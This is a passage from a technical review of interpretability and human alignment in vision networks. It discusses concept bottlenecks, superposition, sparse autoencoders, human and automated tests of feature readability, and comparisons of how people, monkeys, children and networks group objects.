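In the best case, PSPNet lost only 0.2 points when the bottleneck replaced 1,024 channels with 70. This does not necessarily mean that 70 human concepts are enough to label a street.

The list of concepts makes this hard to believe. It has no concept for sidewalks, and its only concept for roads is "crosswalk". The materials include stone and tile but not asphalt or concrete. Road and sidewalk are two of the 19 categories in Cityscapes. The mean fell by only 0.2 points, so no single category can have fallen by more than about four points unless other categories improved. The network must have been using other information in the 70 channels to distinguish road from sidewalk.

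The channels could carry such information because they pass on raw scores rather than yes-or-no answers. A "car wheel" channel might give −3 on asphalt and −5 on paving stones. Both scores mean there is no wheel, but later layers could use the difference to separate road from sidewalk. When Losch and colleagues added a softmax, which turns the scores into competing probabilities and shrinks such differences to almost nothing, the late version of PSPNet fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. The softmax may also have made training harder, so the lost side information may not explain the whole drop.

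A comparison with irrelevant concepts supports the same conclusion. The researchers built bottlenecks of 6 to 86 channels, some with concepts relevant to streets and some with randomly chosen irrelevant ones. The relevant concepts gave clearly better accuracy only when there were few channels, so the names given to the channels apparently matter little when there are enough of them.

The known names could also be used to check Network Dissection's scoring. In four examples, choosing the concept with the highest IoU gave the wrong name. A channel trained on hair was named "torso", with an IoU of 0.07, and one trained on wood was named "brown". Losch and colleagues instead averaged the IoU for the concept's area with the IoU for everything outside it. For the hair channel, "person" then scored 0.57 and "hair" 0.55. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a channel that is never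 active would get nearly 0.5 for any small concept.

Another bottleneck had 50 unnamed channels, exactly one of which was active at each location, so raw scores could not carry side information through it. With this bottleneck placed late, PSPNet scored 77.5%, almost the same as the full network, and used only 40 of the 50 channels. But channels in bottlenecks of this kind mostly matched the 19 output categories rather than parts or materials. The earlier layers had probably already determined most of the labels, and the bottleneck just passed them on.

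None of this shows that ordinary segmentation networks use named concepts. On Broden, ordinary channels scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they match concepts, and training them on named concepts raised this to at most about 0.2. Marcos et al. (2020) also point out in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* that in an earlier network of this type, the path through the later layers from the named concepts to the final labels was highly non-linear and therefore hard to interpret.

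A bottleneck doesn't prevent reliance on context either. The layers before it take input from a wide area and can use a car to detect a crosswalk, and the layers after it can use a car's wheels to label the road. But the bottleneck makes this reliance easier to locate. Someone could erase the cars from a photograph and check which of the 70 channels change in the rest of the picture. If the channels stayed the same beside the erased cars but the sidewalk labels changed, the later layers would be the ones relying on the cars.

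## Asking people what a network's features mean

Network Dissection can only name a unit after a concept on its list. Researchers can get around this by showing people the pictures that activate part of a network and asking what those pictures have in common. This works poorly for single units, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

### Why one unit can have several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that responds to both cats and cars. Pictures generated to activate the unit showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtle property shared by both.

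The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has units. The features then can't each have their own unit, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so they have to share units.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

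The pentagon works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, each neighbour seems active at cos 72°, or 0.31. The two features on the far side get a value of −0.81, which the network sets to zero. A small threshold also removes the 0.31, leaving only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are fully active together, each gets a value of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62, so the network recovers the wrong feature.

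Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, which leave room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, so the errors can be much smaller. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far results from toy networks apply to real ones.

### Pulling the features apart

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for this purpose. Let $e$ be the list of numbers that an image network computes for one patch of a picture. The encoder turns it into a longer list $z$, with one number for each feature:

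$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a typical value $b_{\text{pre}}$, measures how well the remainder matches each of many learned patterns, adds an adjustment $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets many of the results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back.

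In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Another version, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest numbers in $z$. Neither version requires the features to mean anything to a person. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that researchers often assume the features are meaningful to people and seldom check.

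### Choosing between two pictures

The largest early test with people examined single units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed each participant nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. The study covered 767 units from nine networks, and about 76,000 answers passed its quality checks.

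When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no improvement over GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time.

The 80% accuracy came from the easiest possible choice, between the photographs that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme new pictures, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, accuracy dropped sharply. People who have seen the pictures that activate a unit most can evidently recognise similar ones, but they know little about how the unit responds to other pictures.

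Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem. Participants can often get the answer by elimination. If the nine weak examples all show corn, the picture of corn is probably wrong, even if the participant doesn't know what the unit responds to. To measure this, the researchers replaced the nine strong examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

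In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. But the two are about equal when each gain is divided by the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, or 56.9%. The control shows that the raw scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't settle which network is easier to interpret.

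### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer, and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from photographs with category labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, general-purpose networks that others build on. All six except ViT-S are the same size.

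For ViT-B, the autoencoder represented the 768 numbers for each patch as a combination of at most 38 features out of 7,680. There were too many features to test them all, so the researchers picked 559 varied photographs and, for each one, took the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

Participants saw the nine photographs that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded in them, and a synthetic picture generated to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the checks.

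The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the picture with a weaker response than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the share with a weaker response than average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot with an average response therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. If a feature is concentrated in a small area, so that its response is below average in 80% of the picture, a score of 0.86 means the click was in the strongest 6% of the picture, and 0.71 means it was in the strongest 12%.

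Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on that picture would average only 0.35. They would average 0.5 if half of the picture were below average. It is therefore harder to score well on features confined to small areas, but networks with such features still scored highest.

The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the image regions that activate the feature most strongly, as measured by a version of CLIP. The score expected by chance is 0.19. Agreement is how close in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives median scores for clicks (out of 100), plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence rating.

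| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. CLIP was both one of the models compared and the model used to score plausibility, which could have biased the results, so the researchers repeated the plausibility scoring with six other models. ViT-B still beat all four foundation models with each scoring model.

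ViT-B's lead on clicks is less certain. The heatmaps come from a method that hides random parts of a picture. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 over DINOv3 and from 15 points to 9 over DINOv2. The order of the same-sized networks hardly changed, but DINOv3 may be almost as readable as ViT-B.

The clicking task also lacks the control that exposed the problem with the older task. Someone who understands nothing about a feature can still do well by clicking on the main object in the photograph, if the feature happens to respond there. Showing people uninformative examples before they clicked would have measured how much this strategy helps, and whether it helps more for some networks than others. The choice of features may also have favoured ViT-S and ViT-B, because the researchers picked features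 that matter for naming categories, and these two networks had been trained to name categories.

### What goes with readable features

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance at classification, segmentation or grouping patches into objects. They conclude that readability and capability are largely separate properties, but six networks are too few to show that they are unrelated. The correlations with the three readability scores were all negative for segmentation on ADE20K (−0.54, −0.77 and −0.69) and for classification (−0.48 to −0.60). A trade-off between performance and readability is therefore quite possible, although the correlations for grouping were close to zero.

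Two properties did predict readability. One is a rough match with people's judgements of which things are broadly similar. The stronger one is locality, or how concentrated a feature's response is. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the measure is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Locality is 0 when a feature responds evenly across the whole picture and 1 when it responds at only a single pixel. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a feature that responds equally over 1% of them scores 0.91, and one that responds equally over a quarter of them scores 0.51. Locality correlated with the click scores at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. The researchers tested about ten properties on the same six networks, so one or two strong correlations could be due to chance, though a correlation of 0.99 is unlikely to be.

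A feature that responds over a wide area may combine an object with its surroundings. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models tend to learn such features, and they point out that DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, was much easier for people to interpret than DINOv2.

A network can apparently stay accurate without context and still have features that people find hard to locate, so readability is not a reliable measure of context reliance. In Meivar and Avidan's masking test, the largest DINOv2 model kept more of its accuracy without the surroundings than any other network, while the smaller DINOv2 model tested here had the lowest click score. The models and tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

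DINOv2 also produced the most misplaced confidence. People's average confidence was highest for its features, at 3.68 out of 5, although it came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence was only slightly lower for ViT-B, but people did much worse on DINOv2. Perhaps the photographs that activate a DINOv2 feature most strongly all show the same kind of object, so people name that object, while the feature responds to something else in the photographs.

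### Letting a language model do the reading

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Chiaburu and colleagues adapted an automatic score that researchers already used for language models. It has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the patches of many photographs.
2. Divide each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and have a captioning model describe each square.
3. Take the ten photographs that most activate a feature. Give a language model the captions and activity levels for five of them, and ask what the feature responds to.
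4. Give a language model that explanation, with captions for the other five photographs and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activity in each of the 160 squares.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The language model explained one feature from a collection of bird photographs as green vegetation, especially the texture and veins of leaves and grass. Predictions of the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.76 with its real activity. As a check, the researchers shuffled the captions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do contain information about the features' activity.

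To compare the method with people, 16 participants explained two features, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted the features' activity on 20 photographs. Across the 14 photographs where a correlation could be calculated, people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model predicted better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

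This is weak support, because both features were among the most active in the autoencoder and most people found them easy to name. The researchers had also recruited 21 people and removed those whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This excluded the people who couldn't understand the features, although the study was meant to test whether people could. The test shows that the automatic score works tolerably for two clear features, but it gives little evidence of how the score handles unclear ones.

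Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the score with other common measures of quality across three types of autoencoder, three image networks and three collections of photographs. In the table, matching pursuit is a method that picks features one at a time, and each range covers nine combinations.

| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Automatic score | Monosemanticity score |
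|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All three types of autoencoder rebuilt the network's activity well, whatever their automatic scores. One TopK autoencoder had an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but an automatic score of 0.02. Colin and colleagues also used TopK, but with only about 0.5% of the features active, so this low score doesn't mean their features were poor. Among the seven measures, only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those had the opposite sign to what theory predicts. The automatic score had no strong correlation with any other measure.

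The disagreement with the monosemanticity score needs a closer look, because that score had better support from people. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it to measure how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. For $N$ pictures, it is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m \neq n} a_n a_m s_{nm}$$

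where $a_n$ is the feature's activity on picture $n$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$. In 1,000 questions answered by 71 people, the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time about which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one thing. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94% when they were far apart.

As written, the formula divides by the number of all pairs of pictures, so a perfect koala detector that is fully active on 1% of pictures could score no more than about 0.0001. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, so they presumably divided by the total weight of the pairs instead. Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as written, and their scores are lowest for the autoencoder with the fewest active features, as expected when dividing by all pairs. Some of the disagreement they found may come from the formula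 rather than from a conflict between two good measures of meaning.

Other evidence against the usual measures doesn't depend on this formula. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one. The untrained one scored higher on a measure of how well an autoencoder preserves which pictures are close to each other.

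### What a readable feature proves

People may be able to name a feature that the image network doesn't use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. The resulting features scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 after full training. Text and photographs are full of recognisable things, so even a nearly random feature can pick out examples that share a theme. Colin and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing only features that mattered to a classifier, but they estimated importance from gradients rather than by switching the features off.

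People can also give a feature the wrong name, because in ordinary photographs a feature that responds to umbrellas and one that responds to rainy streets will often have the same strongest examples. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by matching features to objects that people had labelled in COCO, then erasing one kind of object from a picture and checking whether the features matched to it switched off. They often did in trained autoencoders, while an untrained one scored near zero. In most types of autoencoder, however, adding features beyond a certain number improved the match with the labels but weakened the response to the erasure. A feature that matches the labels better in ordinary photographs can therefore be a worse detector of the object itself, perhaps because having more features to choose from makes it more likely that one tracking the surroundings will be matched to the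 object.

Even a feature that people name correctly may be unsuitable for the network's task. The two features in Chiaburu and colleagues' user study, branches and water, are human concepts, but both describe a bird's surroundings. A network that used the water feature to identify waterbirds would be easy to interpret but would fail on a duck in a field.

### Alien, unfamiliar or badly extracted

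An unreadable feature is harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform so well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people. The autoencoder could also be at fault. Klotz and colleagues list three known failures:

- splitting, where one concept ends up in several features, such as a striped belly divided into "stripes" and "belly"
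- absorption, where a general feature has gaps that more specialised features fill
- composition, where things that often occur together merge into one feature

Composition matters most for questions about context. If cars and roads nearly always appear together, an autoencoder might produce one feature for both even if the image network represents them separately. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network mixes the two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* adds that some meaningful features aren't single directions, so a method that looks for one direction per feature could return only fragments of them.

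The usual checks can't rule out that the features were extracted badly. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the type that Colin and colleagues used, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

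DINOv2 had the lowest click score, but there is some evidence that bad extraction was not the cause. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each of the six networks from a different random start. 84% of DINOv2's features had a reasonably close match in the new set, the highest share of any network, compared with only about half for CLIP and DINOv3. This makes DINOv2's features less likely to be accidents of one training run, though both autoencoders could have made the same mistake.

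A feature can also be unfamiliar without being alien. Olah and colleagues were confused by a group of units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, until they worked out that the units help to find the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. By Freiesleben's definition, this became a human concept once people could use it and explain it to each other. Colin and colleagues' participants had much less chance to learn, because the whole experiment lasted only 10 to 13 minutes. Letting people practise on one feature, with feedback after each click, would show which of DINOv2's features they can learn to recognise.

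## Comparing how people and networks group objects

Interpreting a network's features one at a time is slow and covers only a sample of them. A broader method is to compare how people and networks group objects. This doesn't require anyone to name a feature, and the same test works for adults, children, monkeys and networks of any design.

### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The remaining two are the pair the person finds most alike. THINGS, the main collection of these judgements, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 kinds of object.

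For a network, researchers calculate the answer from its features. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of pictures $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the third picture is the odd one out. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

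$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ belong together}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because their measure of similarity depends more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

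For example, suppose a network has only two features, one for fur and one for a sandy background, and that the fox gets (1, 2), the starfish (0, 1) and the cat (1, 0). The similarity is 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat. The probability of being the odd one out is then 67% for the cat, 24% for the starfish and 9% for the fox. The network detects the fur that the fox and cat share, but the background outweighs it. Without the background feature, the similarity of fox and cat is still 1 but the other two fall to 0, and the starfish becomes the most likely odd one out, at 58%.

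### Where networks lose the broad categories

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks match people equally well on fine and broad distinctions. It used a new set of judgements, called Levels, collected from 473 people. The three pictures in each triplet came from one, two or three categories. Five people judged each triplet, and a network scored a point if it agreed with the majority. Guessing would score 33%. The table gives the range of scores across networks, before and after the retraining described below.

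| Triplet | One person against the others | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Three pictures from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The networks were best at the third kind of triplet, which is close to what classifiers learn to do. They were worst at comparing different categories. ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, scored 36.1% on those comparisons, barely better than guessing. Training on labels rewards a network for separating dogs from both fish and trucks, but not for placing dogs closer to fish than to trucks.

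Context may partly explain why networks group objects differently from people. ViT-B's features for lizards were close to its features for some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to similar texture, colour or background, but they did not separate the three causes.

### Retraining on human-like judgements

THINGS covers too few pictures for retraining a large network directly. According to Lampinen and Greff, networks soon overfit to those pictures and forget many of their earlier skills. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for human judges. They took SigLIP, left its weights alone, and learned a transformation of its output,

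$$x' = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the list of features for a picture, and $W$ and $b$ are a matrix and a vector fitted to the THINGS answers. A penalty discouraged $W$ from rearranging the features more than necessary. Agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the estimated limit of 66.7% set by people's disagreement with each other.

This teacher then judged 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Most useful triplets contain two related pictures and one unrelated one, so the researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters and drew two pictures from one cluster and the third from another. Finally, they retrained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. For each triplet, the penalty is

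$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability that a pair belongs together and $q$ is the student's. A second penalty kept the student's weights close to their original values.

The student networks improved most on the broad comparisons, where they scored higher than people. This happened because a network that predicts the typical answer will outscore a typical person. Suppose three of five people pick the starfish and two pick the cat. A network that picks the starfish gets full marks. But the researchers compare each person with the other four, so the two who picked the cat disagree with the majority, and the three who picked the starfish face a two-two tie among the other four. People can therefore score at most 60% on this triplet.

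The retrained networks were also uncertain about the same triplets as people. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Retraining also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. It helped in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset when the networks had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 points. These gains suggest that human-like grouping is useful, but they don't show whether the networks relied less on backgrounds, because the researchers did not remove or swap any.

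The first step, building the teacher, may be the most informative about concepts. The transformation can only reweight and mix features that SigLIP already calculates, so those features must already have contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices, even though it had too little weight in the raw similarities. A low odd-one-out score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

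### Training on eight categories instead of a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) made networks' representations more like people's without training on any similarity judgements. They trained hundreds of networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs, but replaced the 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 very broad ones.

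To create the broad categories, the researchers calculated CLIP's features for every photograph and found the direction in which the features varied most. They split the photographs at the median along this direction to get two classes, then along the next direction to get four, and along a third to get eight, each with more than 94,000 photographs.

They then listed the similarity of every pair of THINGS objects, once from people's answers and once from each network's features, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A simple convolutional network trained on eight classes matched people better than the same network trained on 1,000. It also matched them better than every pretrained model tested, including CLIP, which had supplied the classes. The eight-class network was the better match for 82% of the objects. A network trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs,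 about 1% of the total, still matched people better than one trained on the 1,000 categories with all the photographs.

The broad labels contain little information, since eight classes amount to three yes-or-no answers per photograph. But CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so human knowledge helped to determine where the splits fell. Mehta and Bonner checked this by defining eight classes by hand, from three distinctions:

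- natural or manufactured
- small enough to hold in a hand, or larger
- indoor or outdoor

A network trained on these classes also matched people's judgements better than the 1,000-category network did, though slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP's classes. But networks trained on broad classes based on raw pixels matched activity in the brain's higher visual areas worse than untrained networks did.

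The researchers assigned indoor and outdoor labels by category name, so every photograph of a category got the same label wherever it was taken. Grass and sky would still help predict that label in most photographs, so this kind of training can encourage a network to use the background. Yet the network ended up closer to people. Nobody measured how much it depended on backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether its agreement with people came despite context reliance or partly because of it.

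The measure also favours broad groupings. Most pairs of THINGS objects come from different broad groups, such as an animal and a tool, so a network can score well by keeping those groups apart. Training on eight classes does little to teach it to separate a spaniel from a terrier. Mehta and Bonner accept that people need further learning for such distinctions. The Levels triplets that show three pictures from one category would be a good test of what their networks miss.

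### Dimensions that recur across networks

If networks with different designs and training learn the same features, those features might reflect the world rather than the quirks of one network. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in 162 vision models, using 22,248 photographs from the THINGS dataset.

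They first calculated how similar each model's features were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities, $S$, into 50 dimensions:

$$S \approx WW^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension, with a score of zero or more for every photograph. A food dimension, for example, would have high scores for photographs of bread and cake. Two photographs are similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

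To measure how widely a dimension recurs, the researchers paired it with a dimension in each of the other 161 models and averaged the squared cosine similarity of their scores. They corrected this average so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that the dimension appears unchanged in every model. The highest value among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84, so even the most widespread dimensions differ a good deal from model to model.

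People looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least widespread dimensions and 4% of the most widespread. In 80% of the most widespread dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or an idea, and sometimes also looked similar.

The widespread dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more widespread half and a less widespread half. The more widespread half predicted 42% of choices and the less widespread half 37%, a reliable but small difference. Guessing would give 33%. If the best possible predictor would get about 67%, the more widespread half closes only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and that limit. It also more accurately predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in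 recognising objects.

No single design choice explained why some models had more of the widespread dimensions than others. Size and ImageNet accuracy were unrelated to having more of them, and convolutional networks and transformers did not differ reliably. But in one group of networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widespread dimensions than those trained on simpler image tasks, such as removing noise.

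Removing a less widespread dimension damaged a model's table of similarities about as much as removing a widespread one. So networks share some dimensions that people understand, but much of what determines these similarities is particular to each network and hard for people to interpret.

A widespread dimension can also reflect an object's surroundings. Nearly all photographs of sharks contain water, so many networks could develop a dimension for water that gives high scores to sharks, whales and boats. People might call it "sea creatures and ships". The dimension would also pass the study's check that photographs of the same category get similar scores, because nearly all of them contain water.

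### The same choice from different cues

A network and a person could make the same choice in a triplet for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared these reasons in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They fitted one set of dimensions to people's THINGS answers and another to 20 million answers calculated from VGG-16, the convolutional network that Bau and colleagues dissected. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The similarities between objects in one set had a correlation of 0.55 with those in the other.

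Two raters judged what each dimension was about without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mostly about what things are, such as food or animals. The network's dimensions were more often about how things look, such as round or green, or about a mix of the two.

The researchers then took 10 million triplets and removed one dimension at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of the triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice because of quite different dimensions. These triplets would count as full agreement in a score based only on matching choices.

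One of the network's dimensions appeared to match people's animal dimension, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. The dimension may partly respond to context, since cages often surround animals in photographs, but the texture of mesh could also explain the high scores.

The contrast between meaning and appearance may be weaker evidence about recognition than it seems. When people compare three pictures, they can use everything they know about the objects, including facts they didn't use to recognise them. The researchers acknowledge that people may also recognise objects mainly by appearance.

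The researchers altered the background in some example pictures, and the dimensions mostly responded as predicted. A more direct test of the role of context would be to swap backgrounds across many triplets and count how often a network's odd-one-out choice changes. If a network groups the fox with the cat only when both are on grass, its agreement with people depends on the background.

### Monkeys, children and networks

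Networks that group objects differently from adults might have poorer versions of human concepts, or they might have different concepts. Comparing networks with children and animals may help to distinguish these possibilities, which matters in the debate over where concepts come from.

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and adults from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. In each task, the participant saw a sample and chose the better match for it. The tasks became more abstract, from matching objects by look and meaning, to matching shapes by regularity, to matching relations.

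As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices diverged further from those of adults, and so did the monkeys'. Yet the similarities between objects in the networks' internal representations partly matched those of every human group. The researchers suggest that networks that don't behave like adults may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), another summary of the work, adds that larger networks were sometimes better at geometry and relations but could be worse at matching people's groupings by meaning. If so, making a network larger doesn't always make it more human-like.

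The study appeared as a one-page abstract without figures, so the size of these effects is unknown. The comparison with monkeys also needs more detail, because it supports the idea of a shared earlier stage only if monkeys and networks make mistakes on the same trials. Each could disagree with adults on 40% of trials without ever making the same mistake as the other.

A fuller study of shapes from the same laboratory, *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys* (2026), found differences of degree between monkeys and people. Li, Boni and colleagues predicted their choices from the features of the network CORnet and from a list of exact properties, such as right angles and parallel sides. The table shows the weight of each predictor in the matching task.

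| Group | Late layer of CORnet | Exact geometric properties |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane adults | 3.77 | 0.51 |
| Preschoolers | 2.95 | 0.89 |
| Monkeys | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Both predictors helped in all three groups. The list of properties improved the predictions even for monkeys, so this layer of CORnet evidently doesn't capture something about shape that monkeys use. The researchers think this may largely be the ability to recognise a shape after it has been rotated.

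The result may also depend on which layer researchers choose. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, but transformers trained on pictures with text matched them best in their middle layers.

*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) provides evidence that networks learn different concepts from people, not just poorer ones. Qiu and Leong taught invented categories, such as "modi", to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small convolutional network. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. The learners saw six pairs of drawings, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then picked out new members. The defining feature was easy to isolate in clear pairs but obscured by other features in unclear ones. The table gives the share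 of correct answers.

| Defining feature | Pairs | Children, one label | Network, one label | Children, six labels | Network, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | clear | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size | unclear | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Shape | clear | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Shape | unclear | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | clear | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
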